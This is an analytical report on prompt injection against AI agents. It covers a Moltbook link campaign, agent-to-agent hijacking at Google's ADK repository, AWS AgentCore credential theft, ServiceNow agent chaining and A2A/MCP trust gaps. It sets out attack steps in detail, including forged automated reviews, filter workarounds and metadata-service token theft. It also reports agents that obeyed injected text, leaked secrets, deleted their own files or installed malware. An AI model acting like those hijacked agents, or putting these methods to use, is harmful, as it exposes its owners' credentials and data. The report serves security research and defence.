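Zenity Labs found it harder than expected to reach the agents. Moltbook's instructions told agents how to request the 15 newest posts in their own feed, the 15 newest on the whole site, and the ten "hot" posts. The hot list hardly changed, and some posts had been at the top for more than 17 days, although Moltbook's published code contains a formula that should let old posts sink. (Moltbook launched on 28 January, so this observation dates from mid-February or later.) Zenity Labs estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the hot list.

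That left the lists of newest posts, where cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. Zenity Labs writes in one place that an ordinary post stayed among the newest 15 for less than a minute, and in another that it stayed visible for five to ten minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 12,176 posts a day in the week before 25 February. At that rate, 15 posts would arrive in just under two minutes, which is closer to the shorter estimate. The spam therefore gave agents some accidental protection by pushing an attacker's post off the list sooner. When Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community on 14 February, such posts fell there by 83%, which would have kept an attacker's post in view for longer.

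Moltbook also limited new accounts to one post every two hours, and to one every 30 minutes after the first day. It suspended accounts that reposted the same text, for 24 hours the first time and a week after that. The researchers learned about the rule against reposting when they reused their first post, which had drawn five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. A reworded version got no votes or comments, and they couldn't tell whether the wording or the timing was the cause.

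The researchers got around the posting limit by opening more accounts, which required little more than extra email and social media accounts. They don't report how many they had, but it must have been at least 14, because 14 of the upvotes on one of their posts came from their own accounts and a second vote from the same account cancels the first.

By a rough calculation, the extra accounts make an agent much more likely to see one of the posts. Suppose each post is visible for one minute and an agent reads the newest posts every four hours. One account that posts 48 times a day, at random moments, has about an 18% chance of reaching that agent within the day. With 14 accounts, the chance is about 94%. If the agent reads the newest posts at every half-hourly heartbeat, even one account has about an 80% chance.

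A separate cap on new accounts did little to reduce their posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe an 8 February rule that limited accounts to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Total first-day activity fell by 88%, but the average number of first-day posts only fell from 3.78 to 3.57. That average is still above the limit of three, so Moltbook can't have enforced the rule consistently.

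### The rehearsal and the results

Because each live post was visible so briefly, the researchers tested their wording offline first. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts on their own server, replaced one post with a draft, and had their own OpenClaw agents read the altered list. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. For each draft, the researchers recorded whether the agents ignored it, upvoted it, commented on it or followed the link.

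The agents mostly ignored obvious injection patterns. They skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam, and posts in languages other than English did much worse. Posts that resembled ordinary forum talk did best. Zenity Labs gives no number of runs and no success rates, so readers can't tell from the rehearsal how large these differences were or whether the models differed. The results still suggest the keyword searches behind several of the Moltbook counts would miss the posts most likely to work.

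The researchers then automated the live campaign, generating varied posts from templates and upvoting them with their own accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, 21 of them from other accounts, and 19 comments from strangers.

Visits came from more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States, 72 in Germany and 33 in the United Kingdom. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, gives lower totals for the same campaign on its product page, with over 900 endpoints and over 1,400 requests. The page may be older than the final count. Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results, although its report also plays down some of the excitement about Moltbook.

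Other agents republished versions of the posts. Zenity Labs takes this as a sign that content spreads through the network without further effort by an attacker. It links to three examples but doesn't report how many copies there were or whether they kept the planted link. Li cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of all messages on Moltbook duplicated viral templates, so some copies may have come from scripts that repost whatever is on the site.

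### What a visit to the page proves

An IP address identifies an internet connection, not an agent, so ten agents in one office may share an address, and one agent on a laptop may use several in a week. If an agent fetches pages through an outside service, the page records that service's address. Visitors can also include programs that collect links and people who read Moltbook out of curiosity. Zenity Labs states that the map shows only agents that followed the links, but doesn't explain how it recognised them.

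The report also describes the number of agents in different ways. The summary refers to over 1,000 "agent endpoints", the results to over 1,000 "unique agents", and the conclusion to "hundreds" of active agents observed. These figures could all be roughly right if some agents used more than one address, but the report doesn't offer that explanation.

Even a visit that certainly came from an agent is weak evidence that the agent complied with an attacker. Opening links is a normal part of reading a forum, and an owner who connects an agent to Moltbook would expect it. Most owners wouldn't mind if the page was harmless, so getting an agent to open one hardly counts as prompt injection. Giving away an API key is something owners would certainly object to, and a model has far more reason to refuse.

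In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), whether agents complied depended on the request. A researcher asked someone else's agents to list files, run commands and pass on data. They complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records, but refused requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. On Moltbook itself, Tenable's researcher had only minimal success in getting agents to run a command.

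Zenity's figures also don't show what share of agents followed the link, because nobody knows how many saw it. If 1,000 agents followed it, the rate would be 50% if 2,000 had read a post containing it, but only 2% if 50,000 had. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that there is currently no feasible way to log what an agent on Moltbook was shown. Outsiders see only what it posts. Moltbook could perhaps use its server records to estimate how many agents saw the link, but it has not published an estimate.

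The campaign shows that a small team can get text in front of many strangers' agents in days without exploiting a software flaw. The team needed only a supply of accounts, the ordinary posting interface, and varied text, which a language model can easily write. Zenity Labs does not report how much the campaign cost.

It also shows that many connected agents would contact an unfamiliar website because of a post. The web address an agent requests can carry stolen data, as it did in EchoLeak, so API keys could have left those machines this way. The page itself can also hold further instructions, which Moltbook's checks on posts would never examine. Zenity's page held none, so whether the agents would have obeyed them remains unknown.

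### How many agents are active

Zenity Labs calls its count a lower bound on the active network because many agents never saw the posts. Missed agents and shared addresses do lower the count, but changing addresses and human visitors raise it. Unlike a count of authors, the method can detect agents that read without posting.

Counts of authors, such as the one by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, give larger numbers:

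| Source | Period (2026) | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | Accounts that ever posted or commented | 184,909 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Busiest week, during the launch | Accounts that posted or commented that week | About 124,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 27 January–30 March | Accounts with at least five posts or comments | 79,643 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Early February | Accounts active on a single day | Over 15,000 |
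| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Last two days of data, to 9 March | Accounts still active, with at least five actions in total | 3,918 |
| Zenity Labs | Under a week, mid-February or later | Addresses that visited the link | Over 1,000 |

The sources differ on the number of accounts but agree that most soon fell silent. De Marzo and colleagues counted more accounts in their busiest week than Zerhoudi and colleagues did in 40 days (120,852), so the smaller collection probably missed many. Li and colleagues had already found 175,021 accounts by the end of March, so only about 10,000 more became active in the next six months. This fits De Marzo and colleagues' finding that new arrivals had dropped to a few tens a day. They also report that weekly activity fell to less than a tenth of its peak, or below about 12,400 accounts.

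The best estimate is therefore that a few thousand accounts were active over a couple of days in early March, and at most about 12,000 in a week by October. Zenity's 1,000 addresses would be a sizeable fraction of such a network, although the true fraction depends on how many of the addresses belonged to agents.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that its data can't separate autonomous accounts from those that people direct or operate. Li tried to separate them with a timing test. For 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a low result means regular posting. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

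The second figure is doubtful because irregular timing has other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts, but these accounts typically acted again within four minutes and often posted in bursts of less than a second, which suggests that scripts ran them. An agent that checks the site on a timer but posts only in response to certain content would also look irregular.

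### Testing on strangers' agents

None of the agents' owners had agreed to take part in Zenity's test. The researchers limited the harm by choosing a benign link, and asking permission would almost certainly have spoiled a test of how agents treat strangers' posts. An attacker could have used the same method to send agents to a harmful page, so the warning was useful to owners. But the report mentions no ethics review and no attempt to inform owners afterward.

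The harm to each owner was small. *Agents of Chaos* notes that a stranger's request at least uses computing time and tokens that the owner pays for. Zenity also logged IP addresses and plotted each one on a public map. European law can treat an IP address as personal data, and at least 146 of the addresses were in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Spain. The researchers could not control the copies that other agents published.

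*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes a public collection of Moltbook posts, argues that such research needs no ethics board approval because agents are not human subjects. It concedes that the agents' operators may not have expected or consented to the study. The argument is reasonable for reading public posts, but much weaker for an experiment that makes software act on a stranger's computer. It also assumes that only agents post on Moltbook, when people post there too.

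A closer precedent is the discontinued experiment in which researchers posted AI-generated comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) summarises the objections, including the lack of consent, the invented identities and the breach of the forum's rule against undisclosed automation. It suggests that research rules based on individual consent can overlook harm to a community. Zenity's test was much milder because it didn't target people's opinions. But its coordinated votes and extra accounts manipulated a shared forum, and Moltbook presents itself as allowing one agent per person.

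A test that asked strangers' agents for real keys would be indefensible, because an agent that complied could publish a working key for any thief to copy. Deleting the researchers' post would not undo that. Zhang and colleagues avoided even false posts on the live Moltbook site, and built their private replica partly to avoid exposing real agents to manipulated content.

### What a test of key disclosure would need

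A proper test would recruit consenting owners and put decoy keys on their machines, where real keys are usually kept. A decoy gives no access, but it alerts the researchers when someone tries to use it, so they can tell whether a leaked key was only exposed or also tried by a thief. If each agent has its own decoy, the researchers can also tell which agent leaked it.

The researchers would need to record which posts each agent received, because they can't calculate a leak rate without knowing how many agents saw the request. Some agents should read similar posts without the request, to show how often keys leak by accident. The researchers would also have to monitor every channel through which a key could leave, including comments, private messages and web requests.

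Two studies have already used parts of this design. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 attack tasks on copies of real agent software with marked credentials and checked nine output channels for the marks. Attacks succeeded in 20% to 70% of tasks, depending on the model and software. These figures include attacks that used malicious add-ons and cases where a credential was written to the agent's own memory or log, so they are not theft rates. *LivePI* (2026) tested OpenClaw on a rented server with working email and cryptocurrency tools and an invented user's files. This setup is closer to daily use and still doesn't involve a stranger.

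Fernando Irarrázaval put a secret in a file, told his agent never to reveal it, and publicly invited people to extract it by email. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. The rules on hackmyclaw (2026) set a $1,000 prize for the secret and allowed attacks only by email. Willison (2026) reports that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, and that the test cost $500 in tokens and led to the suspension of a Google account.

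This result is encouraging, but it comes from one well-instructed agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. It may not hold for agents with weaker models or without such instructions. An inbox full of attacks may also make a model more cautious than a friendly forum would.

Closed commercial models followed injections from the open web 0.6% of the time. If agents on a network complied at the same rate, researchers would need to test about 500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one leak. If none of the 500 leaked a key, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Both calculations treat the agents as independent, so 500 copies of the same model with the same settings would provide much less evidence than 500 agents set up by different owners.

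## Attacks shown on production systems at Google and Amazon

Researchers can't ethically ask strangers' agents for real keys, but they can examine companies' systems. Two such investigations in 2026 traced a path from one manipulated agent to other agents and to credentials. In a Google software project, an agent's comment could start another agent. In Amazon's cloud, one agent's credentials gave access to every other agent in the same account and region.

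### Google's public and restricted agents

Google's Agent Development Kit is a set of tools for building agents. Google publishes the code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem, or a pull request to propose a change. Only the project's maintainers can merge a pull request, which adds the change to the code that other people download.

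The maintainers of the Python version, adk-python, used agents for some of this work. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, divides these agents into two groups. Public agents started automatically when a stranger opened a pull request or an issue. Restricted agents started only when a trusted member of the project posted a comment beginning with a certain command. The rest of the comment became the agent's prompt.

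Each agent ran in a workflow, a job that GitHub runs on a temporary machine when a particular event occurs. The public agent for pull requests had three tools, which let it read, label and comment on a pull request. An attacker who took control of this agent would seem to gain little, since anyone can comment on a pull request.

The maintainers had connected the agent to an ordinary user account, adk-bot, with a personal access token, a kind of API key that lets a program act as a GitHub user. The account had collaborator status on the project. The restricted workflows checked only the status of the account that posted the command, so a command in a comment from adk-bot would pass the check even if a stranger had prompted the agent to post it.

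### The attack through a pull request

Another researcher had already shown on Google's live repository that text in a pull request could make the public agent print a chosen phrase. Lisichkin built a copy of the set-up, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot, to test whether the public agent's comment could also start a restricted agent.

At first the agent ignored Lisichkin's injected request, which had nothing to do with its standing instructions to check pull requests against the project's contributor guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that followed the guidelines and included test results, and he presented the command as a routine step for handing the change to an automated reviewer. The agent posted the comment, and the restricted agent started and followed the prompt in it. Like the EchoLeak email, the text worked because it resembled ordinary business. Lisichkin doesn't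 report how many attempts this took or how often the final wording succeeded.

When prompted to list its tools, the restricted agent included one for running commands on the machine. The tool was real, although it looked like the model had made it up. The maintainers had connected the agent to GitHub through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools and data sources, and apparently meant it to use only that server. But the settings did not restrict the agent's built-in tools, so it could run any command, including one to read the GitHub token in the workflow's environment variables.

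GitHub had issued this token for that job only, and it allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to the code. Lisichkin at first thought these permissions were fairly weak, then found that they were enough to edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and approve changes as GitHub's automation account.

Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use this to get malicious code into the project. The attacker would first earn some trust with useful contributions, then submit a pull request that mixed a real fix with malicious code. After a maintainer had looked at it and asked a colleague for a review, the attacker would open another pull request, this one containing the injection. The hijacked agent would then make four changes to the malicious pull request:

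1. It would edit the maintainer's comment so that it appeared to request an automated check.
2. It would post a reply from the automation account saying that the check was under way.
3. It would submit a favourable review from the same account.
4. It would withdraw the request for a human review and label the change as approved.

The colleague would see a record of a check that nobody had requested and no agent had carried out. The colleague would still have to merge the change, and an attentive maintainer could notice the forgery because GitHub marks edited comments. Lisichkin demonstrated the forged record only in his copy of the repository. For the real repository, he pointed to an earlier pull request that the automation account had approved after a collaborator asked for a review. This showed that such an approval could appear there, but not that an attacker had ever forged one.

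### The attack through an issue

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, the project added two more workflows, both running an agent built with Google's Antigravity software. The first analysed issues and pull requests from outsiders and commented on some of them. The second wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted member of the project posted a command under it. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, so an attacker could open an issue telling it to post the command, which would start the fixing agent.

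In this case, the fixing agent's workflow held three valuable secrets in its environment: adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key, and the key to a service account (an account for programs) in Google's cloud. A filter was supposed to restrict the agent's commands to two programs, one for managing code and one for using GitHub. Lisichkin found ways around the filter, but an attacker might not have needed them. The two permitted programs already used adk-bot's token, so the agent could misuse adk-bot's account without breaking the filter's rules.

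Lisichkin sent Google a video in which an instruction in an issue caused the bot's token to be stolen and sent to a server he had set up. He doesn't specify in his report whether he recorded this in a copy of the project, as with the earlier tests, or whether the token was Google's own.

An attacker may not have needed the fixing agent to steal secrets. According to Lisichkin, the analysing workflow ran the same script and also had adk-bot's token and Google Cloud credentials in its environment. An attacker who controlled the analysing agent could probably have taken them directly. If so, the restriction on the fixing agent did not protect those secrets, because they were also in a workflow that the public could trigger.

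It is unclear how much a thief could have done with the keys. Nobody outside Google could see which permissions adk-bot's token had, and Lisichkin says it may not have allowed changes to the main code. Google later confirmed that the service-account key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, in a cloud project set aside for managing GitHub. A thief might therefore have been able to run models at Google's expense.

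### Google's fixes and its refusal to pay

Lisichkin reported the pull-request attack on 2 June 2026 and the issue attack on 5 June. Google accepted both reports within a day. By 2 July it had removed the vulnerable issue workflows, although adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed on 9 July that it had hardened the repository, and confirmed on 21 July that it had fixed the problem behind the issue attack. Pillar published the findings on 3 August.

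Google credited Lisichkin for the pull-request attack but declined to pay a reward. The panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change, and that Google doesn't reward attacks on its software that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). The panel was right that the stolen token could not change the code by itself. But the attack forged the evidence that a reviewer would look at, so how well the merge requirement protected the code depended on whether reviewers read the code themselves or relied on the approval.

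For the issue attack, Google argued that the impact was smaller than it seemed because code must pass through a further internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. That is a good defense against malicious code but not against stolen keys, which a thief could use as soon as they left the machine. Google had not yet decided on a reward for this report when Pillar published.

Lisichkin also gave Google a log of injection attempts that other people had made on the live repository. He reports no case in which an attempt obtained a key.

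### One agent's credentials at Amazon

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lets companies run their agents in Amazon's cloud, AWS. On 8 October 2026 Zenity Labs, whose researchers had planted the links on Moltbook, published an attack on it called AgentCorruption. Cornelißen (2026) reports that an attacker who could chat with a single public agent needed only one message to get that agent's AWS credentials.

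Programs in the cloud need credentials to use storage and other services. AWS can issue temporary credentials through a metadata service at an internal address, so that programs don't have to store permanent keys. Outsiders can't connect to this address, but an agent running in the cloud with a web tool can fetch an address that an outsider suggests. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes how researchers got an agent built with the Strands framework to request the internal address and reveal the credentials it received.

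After that, the attacker no longer had to manipulate a model, because the credentials work outside the agent with whatever permissions AWS attaches to the agent's role. AgentCore's default role allowed each agent to read, change and delete every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region (a region is a group of AWS data centres). An attacker could download the agents' code, read their private conversations, send them tasks and take the API keys that their owners had stored. The access was limited to that account and region, as *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) also reports.

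Default roles matter because many customers never choose a role themselves. Unit 42 had earlier examined a starter toolkit for AgentCore that automatically sets up an agent's runtime, memory store and role. A default role has to suit any agent a customer might deploy, so it is likely to be broader than most agents need.

Temporary credentials expire, which limits what a thief can do with them. But according to ClawBeat, the attacker could also alter the agents' long-term memory, and false instructions there could keep influencing an agent long after the credentials had expired. Zhang and colleagues similarly got false information into agents' memories on their private copy of Moltbook.

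A shared role also makes every agent as vulnerable as the weakest one. Suppose a company has 20 public agents, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of taking over each. If the agents can't reach one another, the attacker would control 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 agents on average. If taking over one gives control of all 20, the chance of controlling them all is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the average rises to about 6.6. Agents on the same model would tend to fail together, which would lower the 33%, but the attacker would still need only one success to reach agents that the public can't chat with.

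Cornelißen reports that AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. The first step has been harder since February 2026, though, and according to Zenity, AWS narrowed the default role at some point between June and the end of September. AWS could do that without conceding that the old default was a flaw. But AWS chose the original, broader permissions, and a customer who accepted them could easily have missed that a public help agent could read what employees told a private one. Agents deployed before the change may still have those permissions, depending on how AWS made it.

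Cornelißen considers only the first step of the attack new, because a sentence in a chat was enough to carry it out. Cloud security teams have known the rest for years. A program leaks its credentials, and those credentials give access to more than they should.

### Which of these attacks is agent-to-agent injection?

The pull-request attack at Google fits the definition of agent-to-agent injection exactly. The public agent wrote a comment, which the restricted agent received as its prompt and followed.

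The issue attack is only partly a case of prompt injection between agents. The analysing agent in effect vouches for the attacker by posting the comment that starts the fixing agent, but that comment needs to contain only the command. The fixing agent then reads the issue and gets the harmful instruction directly from the attacker's text.

AgentCorruption is not an example of prompt injection between agents, because the attacker types a message to one agent, which is direct injection, and then uses stolen credentials to reach the others. The rest of the attack would have worked equally well if the same credentials had leaked through an ordinary programming error. An attacker could then plant instructions in the other agents' memories, but through AWS rather than through anything an agent wrote.

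The pull-request attack at Google would have failed if the restricted agent had trusted comments from adk-bot no more than comments from strangers. Reducing trust between agents would not have stopped the attack at Amazon, because the attacker could read the other agents' conversations without deceiving them.

In all three attacks, an agent could do more harm than its own permissions suggested. The public agent at Google could only read, label and comment, but one of its comments could start a stronger agent, so a stranger who controlled the public agent also gained the stronger agent's abilities. Working out what a stranger can reach therefore means adding up the permissions of the first agent, every agent it can start, instruct or log in to, and every agent those can reach in turn.

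### Was the Google case the first?

Pillar calls its finding the first practical, real-world case in which one agent could be used to attack another in production. In November 2025, at least eight months before Pillar published, The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) reported an attack on the business software company ServiceNow that is hard to reconcile with this claim.

When a company publishes ServiceNow's Now Assist agents to the same chat channel, they join one team by default and are visible to one another. If an agent can't finish a task alone, a coordinating program called the Orchestrator looks for another agent on the team that can.

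Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, a company that protects business software, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One could read and summarise support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello created a user with few rights, who could write tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he wrote a ticket containing an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into his own. He added that an agent unable to do this could ask other agents for help.

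When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. The attack worked even though ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on.

The attack worked because Now Assist agents, by default, act with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The administrator could open the confidential ticket, so the agents could too. The second agent added the ability to change records, which the first one lacked.

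In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email. None of these tests targeted an API key, but an administrator account could be worth more to a thief than most keys. The attacks require tools that run without a person's approval. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News that this alarmed him because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". AppOmni sells a product that watches for such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but Costello's account is detailed enough for ServiceNow customers to check their own settings.

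| Attack | How control reaches the next agent | Whose permissions make it possible | Credentials within reach | Agent-to-agent injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, pull request | The public agent's comment becomes the next agent's prompt | adk-bot, as a collaborator | A GitHub token for issues and pull requests | Yes |
| Google, issue | The analysing agent posts a command that starts the fixing agent | adk-bot, as a collaborator | adk-bot's token, a Google API key, a cloud service-account key | In part |
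| Amazon AgentCore | The attacker uses stolen credentials | The first agent's default role | Temporary AWS credentials, then stored API keys | No |
| ServiceNow | The first agent passes on the task | The administrator who started the conversation | None in the tests | Yes |

Costello deployed the ServiceNow agents himself, whereas Google's agents were working on a real project with real keys nearby. But Lisichkin ran the pull-request attack in a copy, so no Google agent is known to have carried it out. Both researchers showed that settings in actual use, or settings that customers get by default, would let one agent misdirect another.

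Pillar may have published the first demonstration that an organisation's own production system was vulnerable to agent-to-agent injection, but this is hard to confirm because companies often fix such problems without announcing them. Accounts on Moltbook had also been aiming injections at strangers' live agents since January 2026, although nobody has verified that they obtained an API key.

### Trust between agents over MCP and A2A

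The agents at Google influenced each other through comments on a website, and those at ServiceNow through the company's own software. Agents can also communicate through a common standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets an agent find other agents, give them tasks and receive the results. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for shared software, that June. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes its skills and gives the address where others can reach it.

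MCP and A2A involve different kinds of trust. An MCP server provides tools, and the program that runs the agent controls how the agent uses the server. An A2A partner is another agent, possibly at another company, and the protocol deliberately hides that agent's inner workings. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, points out that this prevents the client from checking what its partner does with the data and credentials it receives. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, neither protocol includes attestation, a technical proof of what is running at the other end.

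The Agent Card is an obvious place for an attacker to make false claims. In the month Google announced A2A, Trustwave SpiderLabs, a security team that now publishes as LevelBlue, described a rogue agent that exaggerates its skills so that the model assigning tasks always chooses it (LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle*). The rogue agent would then see the data in every task. The attacker needs some access first. In the scenario quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025), the attacker has already compromised one agent by other means, such as through its operating system, and uses the false card to extend control from that agent's work to every agent's.

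Unit 42 studied what a malicious partner agent could do after receiving a task. Unlike an email or web page, which delivers its instruction once, an agent can hold a conversation. It can ask harmless questions, adapt to the victim's responses and build trust before making a harmful request. Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. It attributes the danger partly to developers often designing agents to trust their collaborators by default, and says it found no flaw in A2A itself.

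That last point depends on what one expects of a protocol. A2A works as intended when it carries a malicious agent's deceptive messages to its partner, just as the postal service does when it delivers a fraudulent letter. *A2ABreak* applies a stricter standard and examines whether an attack is still possible when every participant follows the specification exactly. By that standard, a rule missing from the specification can be a flaw even if every program that uses the protocol has no errors.

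Many companies will use A2A to hand a task to another agent and MCP to connect that agent to its tools. Limits on the original task can fail to carry over to the tool call. If an agent that may only read a customer's file delegates the work to one that can also edit it, the tool receives a valid request from an agent with editing rights. The request need not show that the original task was only to read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the limits set at the A2A stage must also apply to the final tool call.

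Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, set out a theory of attacks on this gap in *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026). An attacker gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between the two to gain abilities that only the other provides. The paper gives three scenarios. In the first, an attacker with access through MCP gains greater privileges over A2A because agents pass on trust without checking it. In the second, a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A and introduces harmful tools through MCP. In the third, injected text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does over the other. The pull-request attack at Google was similar in that a comment on GitHub led to the misuse of an agent with tools, but it did not involve A2A.

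In October Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server accepted a web address or similar text from an agent and sent a request without properly checking where it would go. Anyone steering the agent could make the server contact systems inside the organisation's network. Google's flaw, in a tool that connects agents to databases, received a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. Mohiuddin rated JPMorgan's as medium. He also said that five servers run by the US federal government still had unresolved findings.

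Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. They support the prediction, especially JPMorgan's, because the bank adapted its server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, and added the flaw itself. But programmers made the same error in ordinary web software long before MCP existed, so some were likely to repeat it in a new kind of server. None of the five flaws involves one agent injecting another, or an attacker moving from MCP to A2A, so they are not evidence that such attacks work in practice.

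The flaws are more relevant to the kind of theft shown at Amazon. The AgentCore attack also began with software that would fetch an internal address at a stranger's request, and that address returned credentials. An injected agent could do the same by calling a vulnerable MCP server, which would fetch the address from a machine the agent can't access itself. Whether the agent obtained a key would depend on what that machine could reach.

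## Laboratory experiments on trust and spread between agents

In the pull-request attack at Google, one agent obeyed another because the project had given the other agent's account trusted status. Researchers have tested whether models trust other agents without such a setting, and whether an injected instruction can spread from agent to agent without further action by the attacker.

### Do models obey a peer more readily than a user or a document?

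In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to make each one install malware that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. In the first condition, a user typed the instruction. In the second, the agent found it as hidden text in a document. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which could use the command line.

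They report that 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to the user, 83.3% to the document and 100% to the peer. But a model counted as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once, and each had up to 18 chances (six wordings, with up to three runs of each). A model that complied in only 10% of runs would have about an 85% chance of failing this test. The appendix shows which wordings worked on which models, and adding these up gives a finer comparison:

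| How the instruction arrived | Models that complied at least once | Successful combinations of model and wording |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Passed on by another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

On this count, peers succeeded only seven percentage points more often than users, and the difference comes from four models. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 were the most resistant to users, who succeeded in 6 of 24 combinations, while peers succeeded in 18. With the other 14 models, peers did slightly worse than users, succeeding in 70 of 84 combinations compared with 74. This fits Lupinacci and colleagues' suggestion that safety training mostly prepares models for requests from people.

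However, the experiment changed more than the sender. The users' prompts and the documents contained odd spelling, urgent demands or orders to ignore prior knowledge, any of which could make a model less likely to comply. The first agent usually passed on only the command. The second agent's standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to carry out operations, so it might have obeyed a person in the same role just as readily. A fairer test would send the same text to the same agent and change only the stated sender.

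A smaller test in the same paper reversed the order. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only to check a network connection. The attack still worked through a user or a document but failed through a peer agent, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also run commands, the peer attack worked on all three models.

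The setup resembles a company's team of agents, or two partners connected through A2A, more than a forum. It shows that an agent will often carry out a harmful task requested by another agent it was built to serve, but not that an agent on Moltbook would trust a stranger's comment more than a web page. The attack didn't target API keys, although the malware could have been used to steal them.

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the most resistant models still have the same weakness.

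### Apparent authority and agreement

More recent experiments suggest that models respond to signs of authority, whoever the sender is. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that models doing legal work treated a planted note as genuine when it was labeled as a partner's directive. In finance tasks, where the injection was in a web page, attacks succeeded 18% of the time, 3.6 times less often than in the legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 usually resisted openly harmful instructions in the legal tasks, but did so much less often when the instructions looked like an ordinary step in the work.

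*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) also found that success depended on where the agent encountered an injection. When GPT-4o worked with tools, injections were most effective in web pages and reviews. Position also mattered, with a success rate of 39.5% at the start and 51.2% in the best position. These comparisons are between kinds of pages and documents, so they don't show whether an injection is more effective in a message from another agent.

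Both papers found that models often resist an injection by ignoring it and not mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 77% of 200 tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* and completed its assigned work. This protects the agent's owner but gives them no warning of the attack.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the researcher's account number hadn't changed. In a new private channel, however, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. A person carried out this attack, but an agent can choose a misleading name just as easily.

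In the heartbeat study on a private copy of Moltbook, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that apparent consensus among several accounts did more than any other social cue to make agents repeat false information, with rates of up to 61% within the same session.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a similar attack that obtained private data. The researchers worked on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted, exchanged messages and traded. They set up three accounts with official-sounding names, which separately contacted an agent about an invented audit and named one another as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One named five of its conversation partners and summarised each private thread, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some refused, including one that replied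 "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft doesn't report what share of agents complied.

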